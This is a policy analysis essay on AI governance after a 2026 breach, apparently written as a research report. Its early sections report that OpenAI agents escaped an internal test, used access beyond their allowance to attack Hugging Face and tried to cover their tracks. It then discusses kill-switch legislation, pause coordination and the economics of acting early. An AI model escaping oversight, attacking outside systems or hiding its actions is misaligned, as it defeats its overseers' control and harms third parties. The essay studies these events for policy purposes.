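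On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reported 1,224 signers a day later, among them Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. It also quotes a rough count that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

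The signers did not ask anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they only want to be able to pause later. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording far too soft, given that many experts see a real chance that AI destroys civilisation. Mowshowitz replied that getting so many senior signatures required vaguer language, and that preparing now makes a later slowdown possible.

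In Yudkowsky's terms, the statement worked a little like a fire alarm. Each signer could see that senior people at rival companies were worried too, which made it safer to say so. Kokotajlo became noticeably more optimistic that people would choose a careful path, and cited the statement as a main reason.

The breach probably added signatures to the statement, but it did not start the movement. On 4 June, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. The statement is also about companies automating AI research, not about agents escaping from tests, and OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

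State politicians soon went further than the signers. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in early September, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws asked the companies to agree immediately on a shared framework for pacing development. Unlike their laws, the request did not bind developers.

### Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Large developers would have to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down their systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the triggers are a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Rep. Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026),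 presented the bill as a response to the breach and to the Commerce Department's "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic in June.

The bill would probably not have covered the breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the damage, and the breach began during a test. To be covered, a system must also have cost more than $100 million to train and have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If regulators applied the earnings threshold to each model separately, a new model would be exempt for its first months on sale, when its developer may understand it least.

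In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who joins the Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If it doesn't pass, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Even if it became law in December, the department would have 90 days, until around March 2027, to write the rules.

Other members of Congress and state officials asked for explanations. On 3 August, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called Altman in for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. On 30 September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents, which Altman declined to attend. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, suggested making developers pay for any damage their systems cause. The day before the hearing, a nonprofit sued OpenAI in California, seeking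 a court order to keep the company and its agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI says the case has no merit.

At the hearing, senators split over China. Joni Ernst said China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that controls the internet so tightly would let rogue agents run loose in its economy. Both could be right, since Ernst was worried about losing a race to China and Gallego was describing China's own fear of losing control. Neither view gives Washington a reason to avoid an agreement it could verify, but Ernst's is a strong argument against slowing down alone.

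A wider bill on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act, has become part of a separate dispute over whether federal rules should replace state ones. As introduced, it would stop states from adding new duties on audits and incident reports. On 19 November one of its two sponsors described a version that would keep stronger state laws, but a week later that version still had no text. Congress could therefore end up removing some of the few binding rules that exist.

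### Washington and Beijing

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed on the Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments confirmed the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications. In talks before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

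The White House almost immediately limited what the talks could lead to. Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States had also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition. The guardrails will not be binding until the governments define them. Trump also rejected global AI rules that day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

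Washington had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes hugs and warm words alongside unresolved disputes over those limits. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs threatened the improvement in relations. The curbs help AI coordination by keeping chips in fewer hands, which makes inspection easier, but they also hinder it by giving Beijing a reason to suspect that any limit Washington proposes is meant to hold China back.

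### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay, though it looks like the kind of restraint a warning shot should produce. The breach may still have made the decision easier, because a company that slows down after the summer's events looks prudent rather than weak. That is a guess, and Amodei's own explanation is better evidence.

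The six-week delay also gains little time. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues meanwhile, and its rivals have not promised to wait. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and could be far off, but even if it were ten times too low, the delay would gain less than a month. One company acting alone can show that restraint is possible, but it can do little to extend the time left to coordinate.

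### Calls for more open models

Some people drew the opposite lesson from the breach. When Hugging Face investigated the attack, closed American models refused to help because its requests looked too much like hacking, so the company used a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models without such restrictions. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argued that the United States should support open models good enough to compete with Chinese ones.

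Their argument is reasonable for cybersecurity. A victim in the middle of an attack can't wait for a company to approve its questions, and may not want to share private data with that company. But attackers get open weights too. If governments respond to each AI attack by encouraging stronger open models, warning shots will shorten the time left to coordinate.

Robert Trager of Oxford University expects governments to restrict open models instead. He adds that a state that denies people these tools takes on a duty to defend them, much as it defends them physically. That would make restrictions more expensive, since governments would have to supply AI defences for hospitals and small businesses. Companies were already divided over open models before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared. The software developer Simon Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign an open letter praising open models and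 published its own position three days later. In that statement, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, but he warned that people could misuse such models for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

The law professor Kate Klonick objects to the alarm, arguing that hype about AI misdirects regulators. AI companies have an interest in making their models sound dangerous, because a model that can hack another company also sounds like a powerful product. The Kill Switch Act gives Klonick's argument some support, because its shutdown switch is for products on sale, while the failures at OpenAI occurred during an internal test. Staff let the test continue after an alert, and the company had not turned on monitoring that, by its own estimate, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. A rule on how companies supervise internal tests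 would address these failures more directly.

But the breach was more than hype. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour independently, so the public doesn't have to rely on OpenAI's word alone. Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why hundreds of them attacked an outside company and tried to cover their tracks.

### How much the breach caused

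US AI policy was already changing when the breach occurred. In April, Claude Mythos's ability to find flaws in widely used software alarmed American security officials. In early June, Trump signed an order inviting companies to let the government test models before release. Later that week, the Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic, which lasted two weeks. Before the breach became public, the White House was also reviewing a plan for an industry body to set standards.

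| Step | Date | Part the breach played | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause | July | Main cause | OpenAI, by its own choice |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | One of two stated causes | Nobody unless it passes |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | 28 July | Probably added signatures | Nobody |
| Senate hearing | 30 September | Main cause | Nobody |
| US–China dialogue and channel | September | Unclear | Neither side's AI development |
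| Shenzhen meeting | 19 November | Little sign of any | Neither side's AI development |
| Anthropic's training delay | 30 November | None, according to Amodei | Anthropic, by its own choice |

The steps most closely linked to the breach are a company's own precautions, a hearing and a bill still in committee. The strongest government action of the summer, the order against Anthropic, came before the breach. Kingdon thought a policy window needs three things. The breach supplied one, a visible problem, but the politics changed only partly and no agreed solution was ready. One reason is money. Axios reports that about 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a serious slowdown would be expensive for millions of people who never use it.

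The sequence counts against a strong version of Gwern's prediction. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University thought the breach alone might not lead to regulation, but that several alarming events so close together were changing minds in Washington. From April to September, at least, accidents made officials more concerned. That could still reverse if the next few accidents also do little visible harm.

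The incident channel is the closest parallel to the 1963 hotline. Both are emergency lines that two rivals agreed on within months of a scare, and neither limits what anyone may build. Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the channel to a Cold War "red telephone". But Kennedy and Khrushchev had just come close to war, and they signed a test ban less than seven weeks after agreeing on the hotline. In the July breach, one American company's models attacked another American company, and Trump was speaking against global rules about eight weeks after agreeing on the channel. The White House did not say in September what would count as an incident, so it is unclear whether either government would have to tell the other about a repeat of the Hugging Face breach.

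## How urgent early action is

Governments can have good reason to act early on AI even if nobody knows whether the chance to coordinate will end suddenly or erode. Barnett's argument for acting early has four steps:

1. Governments could lose the ability to limit AI in ways they can't undo.
2. They may recognise the point of no return only after passing it.
3. Some measures that would preserve the ability cost little.
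4. Governments should therefore take those measures now, whether or not they want limits today.

The measures include locating AI chips, keeping chip production in a few places, funding research on chip monitoring, and requiring companies to report what their models can do. Barnett also suggests that rivals tell each other where their major data centres are. None of this would stop a company from training a more capable model, so someone who opposes a halt could still accept the argument.

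Barnett's measures address a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper on AI regulation, quotes his summary: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people see the need, change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge did not think the problem was hopeless, and favoured rules that adapt to new evidence. Barnett's measures would make later change easier without requiring anyone to guess now what the change should be.

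### Option value

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists developed the idea in 1974, in Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who replace an uncertain future value with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. Keeping a forest lets them learn what it is worth before deciding whether to clear it, which they can't undo.

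Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates this with two periods. A planner decides now whether to develop the land, and learns its true value before the second period. Let P be the later benefit if the land is still wild and D the benefit if somebody has developed it. The option value of leaving it wild for now is

E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]),

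where E means the expected value. The left-hand term is what the planner can expect by choosing after learning, and the right-hand term is what the planner can expect by choosing beforehand. The difference is never negative, because a planner who learns something can always ignore it.

The same calculation applies to limits on AI, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance that in five years AI will prove so dangerous that limits would be worth 100 units, and an 80% chance that they would do 40 units of net harm. A government that had to commit today would reject limits, because their average value is 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 40, or −12. But if it can first learn which case it is in, it will impose limits only in the dangerous one, and the average value rises to 0.2 × 100, or 20. So a government that opposes limits today should still be willing to give something up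 to be able to impose them later.

The government should pay much less than 20, though. If its evidence about the danger is right only 80% of the time, the option is worth 9.6. If the measures only raise the chance that limits will be enforceable from 40% to 70%, they are worth 30% of that, or about 2.9. If the government would then be willing to act only half the time, they are worth about 1.4. Early measures can still be worthwhile after all these discounts, but only if they are cheap.

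Option value also depends on learning. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* says that delay gains nothing if no further information can resolve the uncertainty. It describes studies that disagree widely on how much option value matters. In Costa Rica, option value justified protecting more forest but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. At Clear Lake in Iowa, a survey of 158 people implied that losing the chance to wait a year and learn more cost them over 75% of what they would pay for cleaner water. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for AI.

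### Irreversible costs of regulation

The first step of the argument leaves out the fact that governments can't always recover the cost of a policy either. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, writes that lasting damage and unrecoverable policy costs "work in opposite directions". If a power company installs equipment to clean its smoke and the pollution turns out to be harmless, it can't get the money back, and that risk is a reason to wait.

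Pindyck's model shows how strong a reason it can be. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends a policy once the harm it would prevent reaches a certain level. If the policy's cost is unrecoverable and future harm is uncertain, the government should wait until the harm is γ/(γ − 1) times that level, where γ is the positive solution of

½σ²γ(γ − 1) + αγ − r = 0.

Here σ measures how unpredictably the harm changes, α is its average growth rate, and r is the discount rate. If σ is 20% a year, α is zero and r is 4%, then γ is 2 and the harm must be twice as great. Raising σ to 40% increases this to about 3.7 times. More uncertainty therefore means a longer wait, the opposite of what Barnett recommends.

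But Pindyck's government can adopt the policy whenever it likes. If the option to act might disappear, at a rate of 20% a year, r in this equation rises from 4% to 24%. With σ at 20%, γ is then 4, and the harm has to be only a third above the ordinary level to justify acting now. The risk of losing the option therefore removes most, but not all, of the reason to wait.

Politics can also make policies hard to undo. Sims notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that unrecoverable costs and political inflexibility often have a larger effect than irreversible environmental damage. An inspectorate with thousands of staff might continue after it is no longer needed. Governments could reduce this problem by giving early measures an expiry date, or by starting with ones that are easy to abandon, such as a register of chips.

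### Thresholds that nobody can see

Even if nobody can see a threshold, it may not be near. Someone could have argued for urgent action in 1990 on the same grounds. Barnett therefore needs evidence of current trends, and cites the rapid growth in the number of AI chips in smaller countries and AI companies' race to automate AI research.

We may also have already passed the threshold. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the opportunity to coordinate has already ended and a 30% chance that it will last ten years whatever anyone does. Acting early then matters only in the remaining 50% of cases, which halves its expected benefit. This weakens the argument for an expensive measure much more than for one that costs almost nothing.

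A hidden threshold can also discourage cooperation. Players in the cooperation experiments stopped contributing when they didn't know where the threshold was, and governments may likewise refuse to share the cost of a measure whose benefit they can't see. Early measures are more likely to succeed if each country benefits from its own measures whether or not others join. For example, a government that knows where its chips are can catch smugglers even if no treaty follows.

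### How cheap the measures are

Barnett says the recommended measures would impose "relatively small costs today" but gives no figures. The table lists the main measures, with a rough judgement of who would bear the costs.

| Measure | Who bears the cost | What delay could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Company reports on capabilities and incidents | AI companies, mainly in staff time | Warning of a dangerous model |
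| Research on chip monitoring | Taxpayers | Time to test it against skilled attackers |
| Location tracking on new chips | Chip makers, and buyers who fear surveillance | The ability to find chips sold without it |
| Renting computing to small buyers instead of selling them chips | Chip sellers, and buyers who want their own hardware | The ability to find small clusters |
| Export limits on chip-making equipment | Equipment makers, and relations with the countries affected | The short list of factories |
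| Exchanging data-centre locations with rivals | Governments that want to keep sites secret | Practice and trust before inspections |

Reports and research have so few drawbacks that they are justified even if the chance of needing them is small. The same is not true of export limits, because Washington's latest curbs on China have already strained the relationship that an agreement would depend on. The third step therefore holds for some of Barnett's measures but is doubtful for others.

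Location tracking for chips is the clearest example of a measure that gets less useful with delay. If chip sales doubled every year, the chips sold in the coming year would roughly equal all those sold before. Waiting a year to require trackers would then roughly double the number of untracked chips.

### What a year's delay costs

Suppose a hidden threshold is equally likely to come at any moment in the next five years, and a measure takes effect immediately. A government that acts today is certain to be in time. If it waits a year, its chance of being in time drops to 80%, and each further year of delay lowers it by another 20 percentage points.

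Delay can lower the chance of success as much under gradual erosion as under a point of no return at an unknown date. If the chance falls in a straight line from 100% to zero over five years, it is also 80% after one year and 60% after two. Waiting does no harm only if the date is known and enough time remains to prepare the measure. The next table shows the chance of success for a measure that takes two years to prepare.

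| Preparation starts | Hidden threshold within five years | Steady erosion over five years | Threshold known to fall at year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Year 1 | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Year 2 | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Year 3 | 0% | 0% | 100%, just in time |
| Year 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

So a government deciding today whether to wait doesn't need to know if it faces a hidden threshold or steady erosion. The difference matters later, when the government can learn something, take a partial measure, or try to catch up.

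New information is worth more if there is a threshold than if the chance to coordinate erodes steadily. Suppose it is now year 4, success is worth 100 units, and an immediate measure uses resources worth 30. In both cases the measure has a 20% chance of success, so its average benefit is only 20 units and it isn't worth taking. With a threshold, though, the 20% is the chance that the threshold hasn't passed yet, and the measure is sure to succeed if it hasn't. A government that can find out will act only in that case, gaining 70 units a fifth of the time, or 14 on average. Under steady erosion, the government can't learn anything comparable, because the chance of success is 20% whatever it checks.

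A government that finds coordination is still possible should also hurry. If the point of no return must come within five years, and is equally likely to come in any of those years, the chance that it comes in the next 12 months is 20% today, 25% if it hasn't come after one year, and 50% if it hasn't come after three. The chance rises because of the five-year limit. If the point of no return could come at any time, at a constant rate, the chance of it coming in the next 12 months would be the same after another year without it.

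Partial measures can achieve nothing if they fall short of a known threshold. If everyone knew that inspections stop working once 50,000 chips are missing, reducing the number missing from 80,000 to 60,000 would not help. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere from zero to 100,000, the same reduction raises the chance that inspections work from 20% to 40%. Uncertainty about the threshold makes partial measures worthwhile, and it also makes each year of delay harmful.

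The two possibilities also differ in what a late start can achieve. If the chance to coordinate ends at a threshold, a government that starts in year 4 will usually achieve nothing but will sometimes achieve everything. If the chance erodes gradually, agreements may become weaker or more expensive rather than less likely. In that case, a late start would reliably achieve something, and giving up would never make sense.

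### Laws that came too early

Amodei now thinks governments have waited long enough, but *Policy on the AI Exponential* also gives a well-informed case for waiting. Anthropic favoured only transparency laws at first because, in 2023 and 2024, it expected serious dangers but didn't know what form they would take or how to test for them. Its own voluntary safety rules had also shown the problem with a fixed list of requirements. Amodei says the requirements that matter very little are likely to take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. Legislatures find it much harder than companies to rewrite their rules.

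Amodei now wants binding rules under which outside experts would test the most powerful models for four dangers (hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research), and governments could block a model's release. Waiting made it possible to write more specific rules. But he worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology, and a law takes time to pass even after people agree on what it should cover.

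Other early laws have been badly targeted. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) gives the example of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, which, read literally, threatened people with jail for sharing a password with their spouse or visiting non-work websites on an office computer. Of the experts who took part in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), about a third thought the approach of the European Union's AI Act would probably succeed, a quarter thought it probably wouldn't, and the rest were neutral. One observed that the law took several years to draft and that many people still found it rushed and premature.

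A rule can also become outdated as the technology changes. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were basing their laws on the scale of pretraining just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer. Caputo's suggestion that gains from scaling up pretraining might be running out has not held up, but the criticism still applies to any law that relies on a compute threshold alone.

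These examples count against early rules on what people may build or do, but much less against measures that gather information. A chip register could become useless if chips stop mattering, but no one would go to jail under it for sharing a password.

### Learning by waiting and by building

How long to wait depends on how fast people learn compared with how fast the danger grows. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) makes this point about climate policy. If scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, waiting can be best, but if they learn slowly and a tipping point could come soon, acting early is better. AI currently looks more like the second case, since models change within months and methods for judging their danger are immature. AI could change this by speeding up safety research, but it could also speed up the development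 of dangerous models.

People may also learn by building rather than waiting. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* considers the release of genetically modified organisms. If people can learn what the organisms do only by releasing them irreversibly, they learn nothing by holding back, and the usual argument for caution can fail. Similarly, if researchers could discover the dangers of AI only by training more capable models, they would learn little from an early halt to development. This is an argument against halting early, but not against keeping the ability to halt.

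*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model, in which a company scales up a technology that it can't scale back down. The company may know more than the regulator and may care too little about harm to others. Going slower now preserves the option of halting later. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up in each period and changes as evidence arrives. Of the policies with this guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would still want to follow later without having committed to it in advance.

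The model includes only one company and assumes the regulator can always enforce the cap. It therefore supports a moderate pace while coordination is still possible, but it can't show how long that will last or how to restrain a rival abroad.

### Saving restraint for the dangerous stage

A government that can hold back AI for only a limited time may do better to wait until AI is close to the dangerous level, because safety researchers learn more from models that resemble the dangerous ones. Suppose each month of a pause removes 1% of the remaining risk if it comes early and 5% if it comes just before the dangerous level. A six-month pause then removes about 6% of the risk if it comes early and 26% if it comes late.

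The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion in *Optimal timing for superintelligence*. Under many assumptions, the best strategy is to move quickly to AI with general human-level abilities and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* summarises his reasoning that without superintelligence, which might greatly extend people's lives, everyone alive today will die within decades, so delay also causes irreversible harm. The best delays usually last months or a few years. They are longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate, because a long delay is unnecessary if progress is very fast and useless if it is very slow.

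This result depends on counting only the interests of people alive today. Someone who also gives weight to future generations would accept a much longer delay to avoid extinction. A reader on LessWrong objected that Bostrom's analysis also ignores what people want, like a surgeon who schedules a risky operation without asking the patient.

Even if Bostrom is right about pausing late, someone must still be able to carry out the pause. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, which is a reason to build and test the tools for a pause beforehand. By then, a very capable model already exists, and nobody can prove to a rival that every copy is gone. A pause may therefore teach researchers the most only after governments have lost the ability to verify it.

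### What can be left until later

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has a memo on which problems people can safely postpone. *Which questions can't we punt?* expects AI to increase humanity's capacity for strategic research a hundredfold, perhaps in about five years, though it could take anywhere from 1.5 to 15. Today's research on later problems may then look trivial beside what AI can do. The memo therefore recommends postponing questions such as how to design laws for living with superintelligent agents, unless someone can show that the answer is needed sooner.

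The memo makes exceptions for choices that will be hard to reverse, and recommends a little work even on postponed questions in case the judgement about timing is wrong. The memo is about research, but the same test is useful for treaties. AI may soon be able to redraft a treaty overnight, so negotiators can leave many details until later. But AI can't give two governments several years' experience of inspecting each other's data centres, or put trackers on chips that people have already bought.

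Two Forethought researchers, MacAskill and Moorhouse, see preparation in general as more urgent. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they argue that people can't always leave such challenges to future AI, and that anyone who waits for certainty will be too late to prepare. They compare waiting to trying to buy home insurance after seeing smoke under the kitchen door. The comparison supports measures that take little money or effort, but insurers know roughly how often houses burn down, and nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI.

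The United States and China also have a reason to negotiate before either is clearly ahead. If each thinks it might lose the race, both gain from a promise that the winner will respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits. Once one has won, it has much less reason to make that promise.

### False alarms

Warnings that don't come true can make later ones less effective. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a group of experts is good at judging danger. If the experts are good at it, their warnings come true half the time, and if they aren't, only 5% of the time. After one false alarm, the official should lower the chance that they are good at it to 34%, and after three, to 13%. People who announce that governments have until next summer to act risk losing credibility in this way if they turn out to be wrong.

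Advocates of early action can avoid some of the embarrassment of a failed prediction by recommending precautions instead of predicting dates. A homeowner who buys insurance doesn't look foolish if the house never burns down. But advocates who ask for an expensive measure have to explain why it can't wait, and any honest explanation includes some estimate of when the danger will arrive.

### How belief in a closing window can backfire

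Leaders who think delay will hurt them may act rashly. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera argued that states are more willing to go to war when they expect their relative power to fall, because fighting now looks better than fighting later. In 1914, for example, German leaders feared that Russian rearmament would soon make a war unwinnable. But another political scientist, Richard Ned Lebow, questioned how often states behave this way. Germany didn't attack in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in revolt.

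A simple example shows how the belief alone can lead to sabotage. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival's AI project will let the rival dominate it, a loss of 100 units. Sabotage would mean a loss of 15 units and has a 60% chance of stopping the project. Sabotaging now is therefore worth 0.3 × 60 − 15, or 3 units. If the government expects sabotage to work just as well next year, it does better to wait, find out whether the danger is real, and act only if it is. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × (60 − 15), or 13.5 units. But if it believes sabotage will have only a 20% chance of working next year, waiting is worth 0.3 × (20 − 15), or 1.5 units. It therefore sabotages the project now, even though it thinks the danger is probably not real.

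The belief that the chance to coordinate is ending can turn into a different belief, that the chance to stop a rival is ending. A government that expects limits on AI to become impossible may start negotiating at once. But if it doubts that its rival will agree, it may decide that only a lead will protect it.

Claims about how much a lead is worth add to this danger. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He uses this to argue that democracies should stay ahead and deny advanced chips to their adversaries. Leaders in Beijing who believed him would have reason to race harder, steal model weights or sabotage American data centres.

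It is hard to tell whether such beliefs have already sped up the AI race, because companies and governments have many other reasons to hurry. The Cold War gives some reason for concern, since the United States built missiles faster partly because it believed in a "missile gap" that did not exist. But in 2026, fear of losing control of AI led many employees of rival companies to ask for tools to slow its development together. Urgency can therefore also encourage restraint if people see a way to act jointly.

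Negotiators can reduce the incentive to rush before a ban. States that expect one may stockpile chips, and companies may hurry to finish large training runs before it starts. An agreement could remove much of that advantage by setting a cutoff date earlier than the start of talks and covering any chip bought or model trained after it. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* adds that governments need a transparent way to slow or pause AI development during disputes, so that a crisis over something else doesn't become a reason to race or attack.

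### Preparing for a crisis

Governments rarely accept expensive limits in calm times, so advocates can prepare for a crisis that makes them willing. They can draft an agreement and have officials study it, have inspectors try out verification methods, and secure commitments that take effect if a specified event occurs.

Governments also have to make such preparations early if crises become less useful over time. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a serious scare each year, and that politics favour a treaty for six months after a scare. A treaty takes two years to negotiate from nothing but four months from a tested draft, so governments without a draft miss every opportunity. Suppose also that limits would still be enforceable after 90% of scares in the first year, but only 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% in the following four years. Governments that are ready today have a 57% chance of at least one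 usable opportunity in five years, compared with 25% for governments that need two years to get ready.

Companies could help test methods of verifying a slowdown in AI development while governments decide when to use them. This division of work would be compatible with the positions of both Anthropic and OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic wanted leading laboratories to be able to check that their rivals had slowed down. Without such checks, Anthropic said, a slowdown could let the "least cautious" developers catch up. OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments must decide the rules, not companies acting alone.

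A country can also start with domestic regulation. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests this may be good, although the group's AI 2040 plan puts international coordination first. A government that already monitors its own developers has tested many of the tools a treaty would need and can show a rival how they work.

Conditional commitments let governments agree on a response before they agree that the danger is real. For instance, two governments might promise to stop larger training runs once AI does half the work of AI researchers. A commenter on MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper objected that by the time anyone verifies that the condition has been met, it may be too late to respond. The trigger has to come early enough to leave time for both verification and the response. If a dangerous model is likely six months after the trigger, and governments need two months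 to confirm the trigger and six more to start inspections, the inspections will start two months after the model is likely to appear.

Preparation can't make coordination feasible again once the chance has passed. Even with a treaty already drafted, governments can't recall published model weights, so officials also need plans to limit the harm from a dangerous model after its release, such as repairing vulnerable software and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

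Governments could also use a plan for a crisis as an excuse to wait for one. They can draft a treaty and leave it unsigned for years, but location tracking works only if chip makers build it in before they sell the chips. If governments postpone tracking until a crisis, they might have a treaty ready but be unable to find the chips it covers.
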